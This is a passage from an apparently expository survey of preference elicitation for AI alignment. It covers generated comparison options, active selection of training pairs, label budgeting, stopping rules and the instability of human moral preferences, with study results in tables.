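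Recommender systems face a stricter version of this limit. *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI for Augmenting Choice-Based Preference Elicitation* (Loepp and Ziegler, 2024) considers adding generative AI to systems that learn users' tastes from their choices between items. An invented film can separate two tastes that no pair of films in the catalogue separates, but the user can't watch the invented film. Invented items can serve as illustrations, like the example articles in OPEN, as long as the system ends up recommending real ones.

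If the question must use real items, the system can look for a real pair close to the ideal one. Replacing each invented item separately with its nearest real neighbour can change the direction in which the pair differs. In Nadagouda and colleagues' ten-dimensional simulations, a nearest-neighbour method did as well as searching every pair when there were 500 items, but stopped improving early when there were 100. Choosing the real pair as a whole, with more weight on avoiding the changes to the ideal pair that would lose the most information, did as well as the full search and took less time.

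### When two attributes always move together

A generator may change attributes other than the one it is supposed to vary. For example, a language model asked for a more cautious reply may add warnings, which make the reply longer. PReF's training data had little protection against this because Shenfeld and colleagues generated contrasting replies by asking the model for two traits at a time, such as "verbose" and "formal", without asking it to hold the other attributes fixed.

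Suppose a user's true weights are 1.5 per point of caution and 1.0 per point of brevity. (As in PReF, the weights needn't add up to one, and β is 1.) In every generated pair, one reply is two points more cautious and two points less brief. Its lead in utility is 3 − 2 = 1, so she picks it 73% of the time. After a great many answers, the system's estimates depend on how it interprets the pairs:

| Interpretation | Weight on caution | Weight on brevity |
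|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The system assumes only caution differs | 0.5 | Not estimated |
| The system scores both attributes, with a prior centred on zero | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| The system also asks about pairs of equal length | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the system estimates the value of caution at a third of its true value. It would therefore trade a point of caution for a point of another attribute worth 1.0, leaving the user worse off by 0.5. If her weight on brevity rose to 2.0, the system would infer that she dislikes caution.

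Scoring both attributes isn't enough to correct the estimate. The answers determine only the difference between the two weights, 0.5, and the split between them depends on the prior. Here, the split makes a user who likes short replies appear to dislike them. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its standard deviation remains 0.71 however many questions she answers, so the full posterior still shows that the individual weights are uncertain. A system that passes on only the posterior mean leaves out that uncertainty.

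Under PReF's rule, the system would respond by requesting a reply that is both more cautious and briefer. If the generator can't write one, the system must at least detect the failure. It should rescore the replies after writing them and update on their actual differences instead of the ones it requested. PReF's estimation formula uses the replies' base scores, but this protects only against changes that the base functions measure.

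A designer can detect much of this before asking users anything, by generating a few hundred pairs and checking how strongly the differences in one attribute correlate with the differences in another. The scores should come from something other than the model that wrote the replies, since that model may also score longer replies as more cautious. People can also judge one attribute at a time, choosing which reply is more cautious and, separately, which is longer. The designer can then test the weights on pairs of equal length. On such pairs, the system in the second row predicts that the user will pick a reply with a two-point lead in caution 73% of the time, but she will pick it 95% of the time.

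### Options that look wrong or never appear

Unrealistic options bias the estimated weights if the flaws occur more often at one end of an attribute. Suppose the generator makes one reply two points briefer than the other, but the cuts leave it clumsy. If each point of brevity adds 1.0 to a reply's value for the user and the clumsiness subtracts 1.0, the briefer reply is ahead by 1.0 instead of 2.0. A system that doesn't score clumsiness will then estimate her weight on brevity at half its true value. If both replies are equally odd, the penalties cancel, but she may answer less reliably, which would shrink all the estimated weights towards zero.

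The search for informative questions can also lead to options that people can't judge. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang showed people images synthesised between two digits, such as 5 and 7, and asked them to click on an image at the edge of recognisability. An algorithm that learned from their answers did worse than all three algorithms that learned from ordinary examples. Baum and Lang suggested that people can't find such a boundary.

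Tests with simulated users can miss this fault. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) used a trained model as the labeller because each run of a generator produces new texts that need new labels. Such a model will label garbled text without flagging it. A study with people can ask them to flag replies that seem unnatural, repeat some questions to measure consistency, and compare the weights from generated pairs with those from ordinary ones. If dropping the flagged pairs changes a weight substantially, that weight probably reflected the flaws.

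If the options leave out the one a person wants most, collecting more answers can make the resulting error worse. A generator that writes the best reply for various linear weights will produce K and M, the two extreme replies from the earlier Pareto front example, but never the compromise, L. A user who wants L may find K and M equally bad and pick each about half the time. With more answers, the system's estimate that she weights the two qualities equally becomes more certain, and equal weights score L below both K and M. The estimate therefore gives no reason to offer L, and pairwise choices alone can't show that she disliked everything she saw.

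A "neither" answer helps only if it distinguishes a pair of good replies from a pair of bad ones, which the tie option in PReF's human study didn't do. The system can also occasionally show a reply it didn't optimise, or let the user edit one. If she rewrites M into something like L and the model gives her version a lower utility than M, either the formula is wrong or an attribute is missing. Astudillo and Frazier's final menu offers some protection by letting the user overrule the learned weights, but she can choose only from designs the system has tried. Lin and colleagues warn of the same risk in setting the range of outcomes to ask about, since too narrow a range can exclude the ones that matter.

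## What active selection saves, and how a budget is divided

Active selection can be used to learn a single user's weights, where there are only a few unknowns. After 20 answers from a noisy simulated user judging summaries, AMPLe's selection rule left half as much error as random questions did. Active selection can also be used to choose which comparisons annotators should label when a developer trains a whole model, but the gains there can be much smaller.

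Selection saves effort mainly by skipping questions whose answers the system can already predict. When there are only three weights to learn, a dozen good answers are enough for the system to guess what the user would say about a typical pair, so asking about a random one is usually a waste. A language model trains on thousands of unrelated prompts, and a label on two answers about tax law is little help in predicting which of two poems the user would prefer. The model can still learn something from almost any pair, so selection saves less.

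The pools also differ. In *online* training, the model writes new replies at every step and a judge labels pairs of them, so even random pairs reflect the model's current behaviour and vary without anyone selecting for variety.

### Random pairs in online training

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues (not the AMPLe team) tested whether selection still helps under these conditions. They trained four open-weight models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online direct preference optimisation, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. In half of the runs, they picked pairs of replies at random. In the other half, they used a selector that first kept the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs whose scores under the model differed most. Both halves used the same number of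 labels.

The judges were other models, including a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to one from the same model before this training. Oh and colleagues also measured how much the training changed average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, since a model can win more comparisons while getting worse at other tasks.

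Across the 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 and selected pairs in 10. Many of the differences were well within the variation between training runs, of which there were usually three. These five combinations show the range (± is one standard deviation):

| Goal, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
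|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 55% ± 20 | 76% ± 20 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 93% ± 3 | 72% ± 2 | −1.6 ± 4.7 | −0.4 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 55% ± 0.1 | 49% ± 1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 81% ± 2 | 44% ± 34 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |

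Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random pairs. The difference matters most when labels are nearly free, as they are when a model supplies them. If people had to read and compare the replies, three extra minutes of computing per cycle could be a small part of the total cost. Even then, active selection would be worthwhile only if it reduced the number of labels needed, which it didn't do here.

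Oh and colleagues did find one benefit. When they trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness, some runs with random pairs collapsed and the model lost much of its general ability, while runs with selected pairs stayed stable. They suggest that selection may reduce variance in fragile models. I'd be cautious about that, because in the last row of the table, their own results show selection lowering the average. Both methods also lost more than nine points when Gemma learned instruction-following from Skywork's labels.

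The win rate can't be trusted by itself either. In one Gemma run with Beaver as judge, the win rate had climbed above 70% by step 500, even though replies had shrunk from about 206 characters to nothing in all 16 samples.

Oh and colleagues list several limits. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and with stronger models selection might add even less, or the models might behave differently. They took prompts from only two datasets. They also tried only one selector, which I think is the most important limit. It picks pairs in which one reply seems far better than the other, whereas D-optimal design tends to pick pairs that are nearly tied and whose replies differ in uncertain ways. The result is evidence against the selector they tried, and it means that advocates of other selectors need to show that theirs help.

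### Where selection has helped

Shen and colleagues had already compared eight ways of choosing pairs to train reward models, rather than language models. The methods included D-optimal design and a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 pairs from ten replies to each prompt, and selected 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by two versions of D-optimal design learned fastest and varied least between runs, on two datasets and with replies from three language models. These models ranked replies more accurately and picked better ones out of 500 candidates.

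D-optimal design worked better still with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. It also improved when it could compare replies to *different* prompts, which expanded the pool to about 25 million pairs per round, from which the system sampled 20,000. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network whose input was a fixed numerical summary of each reply.

This setting is closer to learning one person's weights. The selection rule treats the network's last layer as a weighted sum and chooses pairs that help estimate the weights precisely, while the replies stay the same throughout. This may be why selection worked here and not in online training, though the two studies also used different selectors. Shen and colleagues warn that their method depends on the numerical summaries capturing what matters. The experiments used existing reward models in place of human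 annotators, so they didn't test whether people can answer the chosen questions.

### Buying one attribute at a time

A label can also cover only part of a comparison. If a developer wants separate judgments of helpfulness, caution and brevity, labelling every pair on all of them takes three judgments per pair instead of one, and some will only confirm what the model already does.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, present OGC-DPO, which buys a label for one attribute of one pair. The policy (the language model in training) implies a probability $q$ that the first reply is better. For each attribute $k$, a small add-on model estimates the probability $p_k$ that a judge of that attribute would pick the first reply. The value of the label is

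$$|q - p_k| \cdot \sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1} \phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the direction in which the label would push the policy's parameters and $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for attribute $k$ have covered. The product is large when the label would probably change the policy and would do so in a new direction.

Suppose $q$ is 0.5 for a pair of replies, and the estimates are 0.1 for caution and 0.55 for helpfulness. If both attributes have had similar labels so far, the caution label is worth eight times as much as the helpfulness label, 0.4 against 0.05. If an attribute's estimate were also 0.5, the label for that attribute would be worth nothing, but entropy sampling would rank it first because its outcome would be as uncertain as possible.

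The score is higher for pairs on which the attributes conflict. If a caution judge prefers one reply and a helpfulness judge prefers the other, a single policy must disagree with at least one of them, so at least one label will be worth collecting. When Vu and colleagues excluded such pairs, which some developers discard as noise, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

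Each method had 1,800 labels, 300 in each of six rounds. OGC-DPO chose its first 300 at random to form its initial estimates. The table compares its average reward with that of random (pair, attribute) choices. The two-attribute figures are on a different scale from the rest, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Attributes | Model | Random | OGC-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Qwen3.5 9B | 9.37 | 10.72 ± 0.06 | 1.35 |
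| 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27 ± 0.09 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 9.42 ± 0.15 | 9.66 ± 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Qwen3.5 9B | 79.69 ± 0.27 | 80.01 ± 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 78.05 ± 0.20 | 78.70 ± 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 75.22 ± 0.26 | 75.46 ± 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.46 ± 0.15 | 69.55 ± 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.38 ± 0.20 | 69.67 ± 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Gemma 3 4B | 67.86 ± 0.05 | 67.97 ± 0.05 | 0.11 |

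With two attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness, the gains are clear. The weaker of the two also improved, from 3.79 to 7.66 for Llama. With four and five attributes the gains are small, and several are no larger than the reported spread. That spread comes from repeated evaluations of the finished model, so it leaves out the variation between training runs that *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows. Reward models supplied the labels and also scored the results. GPT-4o, a separate judge, also favoured OGC-DPO over random choices with two attributes, though by less than one percentage point for Gemma.

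The accounting assumes that every label costs the same. Vu and colleagues point out that if an annotator can judge all the attributes at once, a developer should budget by pairs rather than by labels. Suppose reading two replies takes a minute and each judgment takes ten seconds. Judging one pair on five attributes takes 110 seconds, while judging five pairs on one attribute each takes 350. A method that spreads its labels over many pairs can therefore take more annotator time even if it uses fewer labels.

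### When to stop asking

When a system questions a single user, it takes her time, tries her patience and asks her to reveal things about herself. It should stop when no remaining question is worth that burden. Whether a question is worth it depends on how long the answer will be useful.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study assistants that carry out many online tasks for the same person, such as booking flights and ordering supplies. They value a question about preference $m$ by

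$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \Delta U_k(m)\Big] - c_{\text{effort}}(m) - c_{\text{disclosure}}(m)$$

where $\Delta U_k(m)$ is how much better the assistant would do future task $k$ if it knew the answer. Suppose a question about seats costs 0.15 and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current booking will never ask, however often the user flies. One that looks ahead should ask if it expects more than three bookings.

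The assistant ranks questions by net value per unit of effort, asks the best one, and recalculates after each answer, since knowing the user's preferred cabin may make her seat preference less important. It stops when no question has a positive net value or when it reaches the limit for that session. It can return to questions it has put off, but it doesn't repeat one the user has refused. A refused question still takes effort, but the disclosure penalty applies only if she answers.

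This rule measures the benefit of questions in task quality, whereas the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues measures their burden in bits. Someone still has to decide how much task quality a minute of the user's time is worth.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 180 simulated users with ten tasks each. Net utility is total task quality minus the penalties for asking.

| Policy | Questions asked | Task quality | Net utility |
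|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Consider only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Consider future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Know the answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Among realistic policies, asking every question gave the best service, but it did worse than asking nothing once the burden of the questions was counted. Removing the effort penalty from the forward-looking rule had a similar but smaller effect. The assistant asked 1.79 times as many questions and task quality rose by 0.07, but net utility fell by 0.26. Removing the disclosure penalty increased the sensitive information revealed by more than half and changed task quality by only 0.007, so in this test the extra disclosure brought the user almost no benefit.

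Looking ahead had a modest advantage over ten tasks, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was larger over 20 tasks, where about a third of the preferences worth asking about wouldn't have been worth a question for any single task. The forward-looking rule asked about 80% of these, and the rule that considered only the current task asked about 5%. Asking about more of them isn't always better, though. The planner with perfect knowledge asked about only 45%, and 39% of the forward-looking rule's questions over ten tasks turned out to have no benefit.

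Wang and colleagues gave every question the same penalty, so their simulated users never tired. Suppose instead that a user loses patience, and the penalty starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.03 with each further question. If ten questions are each worth 0.20, the assistant should stop after four, because the fifth would carry a penalty of 0.22. With a flat penalty of 0.10, it would ask all ten. A designer could estimate how fast the penalty rises from how often users skip questions or abandon the session.

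### Whose answers to buy

A developer collecting labels from many people has to divide the budget among them. Language models often fill in the labels the developer doesn't buy, by using a description of each person to predict their choices. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Spending the budget wherever it most reduces the average error can leave a few people badly represented.

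Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, let the developer set this balance explicitly. Each person $i$ has a score $U_i$, which is one minus the average squared error in their labels. A label bought from the person counts as having no error. The method, called WAPA, maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \, \frac{(U_i + 0.5)^\rho}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the priority that the developer gives to person $i$. If $\rho$ is 1, an improvement counts the same whoever gets it. Lower values give more weight to people whose preferences the labels currently represent worst.

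With $\rho$ at −5, the same small improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for a person with a score of 0.77 as for a person at 0.87. If the developer doubles the priority of the person at 0.87, that person comes first again. Importance to the application and poor representation are separate reasons for asking someone, and they can favor different people.

The developer doesn't know the errors before buying the labels, so WAPA estimates them by comparing the main model's prediction with the average prediction of three other models. Suppose the main model gives a reply a 90% chance of being preferred and the others average 50%. The expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41. If the main model had predicted 50%, the expected squared error would be 0.25 whatever the others predicted. WAPA therefore prioritizes confident predictions that are far from the other models' average,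 whereas entropy sampling prioritizes uncertain ones. It buys one label at a time, always the one with the largest estimated gain. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best allocation for the estimated errors, though not for the true ones.

The tests of WAPA used collections of invented people with synthetic preferences, and the labeling budget covered 20% of the comparisons. The table gives the scores for the African collection, multiplied by 100. The "priority group" is a randomly chosen tenth of the people.

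| Allocation | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double priority for the group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the group's priority raised its score by four points and lowered everyone else's only slightly. Both changes were this small partly because $\rho$ was low. With $\rho$ left at 1, the same doubling sent over a third of the budget to the group and raised its score by nine or ten points in each of the four main collections, but it lowered the average score and the scores of the worst-represented people by more.

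These differences mostly disappeared when Ding and colleagues trained a language model on the labels and measured how well it predicted people's choices on new comparisons. In two collections, changing the priorities moved each of their measures by at most 0.13 percentage points, while WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. Choosing informative comparisons therefore mattered more than changing the priorities. A larger share of the labelling budget doesn't guarantee a group more influence over the trained model, so a developer who promises that influence should check the model.

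In a small test, 13 people ranked replies by how well they suited the invented people. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, against 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels. Having raters judge from descriptions is easier to arrange than asking the people the system will serve, but it provides less evidence of what those people prefer.

### Asking how much the worse off should count

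Ding and colleagues set $\rho$ by hand. One could instead ask people how much priority the worse off should have, and this may take surprisingly few questions. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, assume that a person judges an outcome by combining the losses $s_g$ of the groups it affects:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, s_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The group weights $w_g$ are known and only $p$ is unknown. At $p = 1$, the person cares about the average loss. As $p$ grows, the largest loss counts for more, until only the worst-off group matters. (The formula applies to losses and WAPA's to benefits, so $p$ can't simply replace $\rho$.)

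Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One policy gives the first group a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 10, and the other gives each group a loss of 6. Someone who cares about the average picks the unequal policy, with an average loss of 5. Someone who cares only about the worst off picks the equal one. The preferred policy changes at a $p$ of about 1.36, so a person's answer shows whether their $p$ is above or below that value. If they pick the equal policy, the next question can raise its loss to 8 for each group, which tests whether their $p$ is above about 3.1.

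Each answer halves the range that could contain the equal loss she considers as bad as the unequal policy, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. With two equal groups, 12 questions are enough to estimate any $p \ge 1$ so closely that the formula is off by at most 0.0001 for losses between 0 and 1.

The result holds only if the person answers without mistakes, as with any binary search, and has views that fit the formula. Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, not people. It needed ten questions or fewer on average, but in a disaster-relief scenario the answer depended on where the search began. Searches that started at $p = 1$ ended close to the average-loss view, while those that started at the other extreme tended to end with more concern for the worst off. The method had converged quickly, but not on a stable view.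 Running the search from both ends takes only a few more questions and would show whether people's results also depend on the starting point.

### Combining the answers

A developer also has to combine the answers, and the standard method can overrule a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies tests from voting theory to reward models that score options by a weighted sum of features. One test is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the model should rank the first higher. Another is that if some set of weights gives a ranking that matches the majority's preference on every pair, the model should produce that ranking. The standard method, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled comparisons, fails both tests, as does a broad class of similar methods.

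A small example shows how. Everyone likes accuracy, with a weight of 0.5. On formality, 80% of people have a weight of 1 and 20% have a weight of −1. They compare every pair of these four replies and never make a mistake:

| Reply | Formality | Accuracy | Rank for the 80% | Rank for the 20% | Fitted score, relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 5.1 | 3 | 1 | −0.05 |
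| U | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.90 |
| V | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1.78 |

Everyone prefers T to S, because the two are equally formal and T is slightly more accurate. The fitted model still ranks S above T, because it gives formality a weight of 0.90 and accuracy a weight of −0.46. Accuracy gets a negative weight because U and V each beat S 80% to 20%, although V is much more formal than U. With two features, the best fit offsets V's extra formality by counting its accuracy against it.

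More answers wouldn't help, because the example already has complete and perfect data. A model that could give each reply any score would rank T above S, but it couldn't use the features to score a new reply. The 2024 paper proposes a different rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority, as far as some set of weights allows. The rule never overrules a unanimous preference.

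Recording who gave each answer also solves the problem in this example. Estimating each group's weights separately gives a positive weight on accuracy for both groups, so any weighted average of the two is also positive.

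## When answers are noisy, unstable or wrongly modelled

Estimating a person's weights works only if she has one set of weights, keeps it throughout the interview and combines the attributes as the model assumes. People violate these assumptions in four ways. They make slips, mostly when two options are close. Their weights vary from one answer to the next. They change their minds, during the interview or after it. And some decide by a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Any of these could produce two contradictory answers, but each cause affects the posterior differently.

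### What happens to the posterior

Slips do the least harm, because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for them. If β is about right, slips slow learning, but the posterior still narrows around the true weights.

Wavering preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose a user cares only about helpfulness and caution. She gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and caution 0.3 on 60% of occasions, and reverses the weights on the rest. The system keeps offering pairs in which one reply is a point more helpful and the other a point more cautious, and she picks the more helpful one 60% of the time. With β at 5, the weight on helpfulness that best fits these answers is 0.54. After 1,000 answers the posterior's standard deviation is below 0.01, even though she never uses that weight.

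Larger differences between the replies would expose the problem. If they differed by six points on each attribute, someone with a steady weight of 0.54 would pick the more helpful reply 92% of the time, but this user would still pick it 60% of the time. The larger gap strengthens her preference for whichever reply she favours on that occasion.

When a person changes her mind, her old answers still count. Suppose a system is trying to work out whether she cares most about helpfulness or most about caution. Each answer favours one hypothesis over the other by 4 to 1. After ten answers in favour of helpfulness, the odds are about a million to one. If she then comes to care more about caution, the system needs ten answers in favour of caution to return to even odds.

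If the model assumes the wrong decision rule, the posterior settles on the weights that best match the person's real rule on the pairs in the interview. Suppose someone is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney, and gives two points to any patient with dependents, however many there are. A system that assumes a fixed value per dependent, and has only asked about patients with no dependents against patients with one, will estimate that value at two points. It will then predict that a patient with three dependents beats a patient with one by four points, when the person gives both patients two points.

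### Where active selection loses its advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with each of these problems and compared three ways of choosing up to 50 questions. One picked pairs at random. *Version-space* selection picked the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate. Bayesian selection used a Gaussian process to pick the pair with the highest expected information gain. For each method, a linear model learned from all the answers so far and then predicted 1,000 new choices. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

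| Trouble | Bayesian selection compared with random | Version-space selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Slips near ties | Better, even when slips were common | Better when slips were rare, otherwise similar |
| Weights that waver around an average | Similar at almost every level of wavering | Similar at almost every level of wavering |
| One change of preferences, 5 attributes | Often ahead again within 10 to 20 answers | Slower to recover |
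| One change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 attributes | Often similar or worse for the remaining questions | Often similar or worse for the remaining questions |
| Choices that follow a decision tree | Slightly better with many attributes, similar or worse with few | Similar or worse with few attributes |
| Interactions between attributes, or attributes missing from the list | Better if there were few of them | Better if there were few of them |

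Some of the simulated people who changed their minds dropped every attribute but one, or began by considering only one attribute and later added the rest. Others switched to entirely new weights, and both active methods recovered worst from this kind of change.

Active systems recover slowly when preferences change because they choose each question using outdated estimates. Suppose a system has learned that a user's weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on caution. It looks for near-ties, so it offers pairs in which one reply is a point more helpful and the other is four points more cautious. If her weights have since swapped, the cautious reply scores three points higher overall, and she is almost certain to choose it. Her answer shows only that her weight on helpfulness is now below 0.8. Random pairs would include some that are near-ties under her new weights. The active system eventually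 finds such pairs too, but with ten attributes it has many trade-offs to relearn.

A wrong model does similar damage from the start. A system that assumes linear preferences scores each question by what the answer would reveal about the weights, and that answer may reveal very little about a threshold or an interaction.

Scale may partly explain the contrast between slips and wavering. Attribute scores ran from 1 to 10, and if they were spread evenly over that range, the same value of the noise parameter disturbed the difference in utility about four times as much in the wavering simulation as in the slips simulation. Each simulated person also had only one kind of problem, whereas a real person may have several at once.

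### How often people change their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured instability in real people by asking them the same questions on different days. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their attributes in a new order. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with many more people.

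| | Boerstler and colleagues, study one | Boerstler and colleagues, study two | Keswani and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 in two weeks | Up to 10 in two weeks | 3 to 5, about two days apart |
| Attributes per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Times each repeated pair appeared per session | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers that differed from the person's usual choice | 10% on the one pair that divided participants | 12–14% on the three pairs that divided participants | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

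(The abstract of the 2024 study gives 10–18%.) These figures measure how often people departed from their most frequent choice for a pair, so they understate how often two answers to the same question disagree. Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time, independently each time, will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time.

The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found for inconsistent answers was how close the two patients scored under each person's own estimated weights. On easy pairs, people repeated their usual choice about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants, people were more consistent when the gap between the two scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. Haste is an unlikely cause, because unusual answers took longer than usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). The number of differing attributes didn't explain much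 either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five, as the hard pairs did.

This pattern fits slips near ties, the trouble that the Bradley–Terry formula handles best, although active elicitation relies heavily on such pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 88–89%, so much of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. Slips by the real participants could account for the rest.

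Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, hardly less than models of the same person. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models of the same person learned from one session each, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, so sampling error lowered the agreement within a person more.

The larger study has better evidence of change. Models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but slips alone would produce no trend over time. Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by how stable their answers and their models were. One type of model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both counts than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some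 of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a person's answers better than her own consistency allows. But predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse as time passed after training.

The general public's rates may be higher than these. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and people who return are probably more careful than those who drop out. The participants also had no stake in the decision.

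### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 American adults about the same kind of choice. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, some considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, and some cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years. Four changed an opinion they had given earlier in the interview, and six weren't confident in their judgments.

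A linear model predicts people's choices very well, even though it should struggle with such rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected, using a model that learns a curve for each attribute. The curve can represent thresholds and can depend on the value of another attribute. This model predicted 90% of new choices in both studies. Logistic regression, which gives each attribute a fixed weight, predicted 90% and 89%.

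The two models can describe the same person differently even when their accuracy is close. For one participant, the curves showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that the expected gain in life mattered only for patients without dependents. Fixed weights can't represent either pattern, but they predicted 76% of this person's choices, compared with 78% for the curves. The participant's real rule is unknown, so the curves may be wrong too. In a simulation with known rules, the curves recovered the thresholds and scored 89%, compared with 85% for logistic regression.

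A high score on random pairs doesn't show that the rule is right, because most rules agree on most pairs. A wrong rule errs in the remaining cases, such as a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with three.

### Preferences that form during the interview

Lichtenstein and Slovic, and later Slovic alone, argued that people often have no stored answer and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. This challenges the discussion so far, which has assumed that there is a preference to find. The student in the gambling experiment always chose the safe bet and always priced the long shot higher, so he was consistent within each form of question but not between them. Consistent answers to a repeated question are therefore weak evidence of a preference that exists independently of the question.

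Even if people construct their preferences when asked, not every answer is arbitrary. When people in the kidney studies saw the same pairs again days later, with the patients in a different order, they almost never changed their choice on easy pairs and usually repeated it even on hard ones. A system can learn a good deal from answers this repeatable.

The disagreement affects what more data can achieve. If answers are noisy reports of a fixed preference, averaging more of them gets closer to that preference, but if people construct their answers, it gets closer to whatever that kind of question tends to produce. Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may have a firm view on whether she wants medical warnings and none on how many extra words she would accept to get one. The safest trade-offs to rely on are those that stay the same when people are asked again on another day and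 with another form of question.

Construction can also explain why preferences settle. In the larger kidney study, many participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have been working out what they thought, in which case a system should trust the later answers, or getting tired, in which case it should trust the earlier ones. Sessions were about two days apart, so tiredness within a session can't be the whole explanation, but boredom with the study could be. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

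### When there is no preference to report

Sometimes a person compares two options carefully and finds neither better, yet they don't seem equally good. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*, and test for this by improving one of them slightly. Suppose a user can't choose between a warm, rambling reply and a precise, cold one. If she thought them equally good, cutting a needless sentence from the warm reply should make her prefer it to the cold one. If she prefers the shortened reply to the original warm one but still can't choose between it and the cold one, the warm and cold replies were incomparable.

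No utility function fits these answers, because the cold reply would need the same utility as both versions of the warm one, and one of those versions is better than the other. If the system forces a choice each time and she picks at random, it will treat the cut as having no value to her and lower its estimate of how much she values brevity.

People report indecision when choosing who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that fine-tuning language models made them express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when it was appropriate. A system therefore has to learn which choices a person can't make, not just how often they are undecided.

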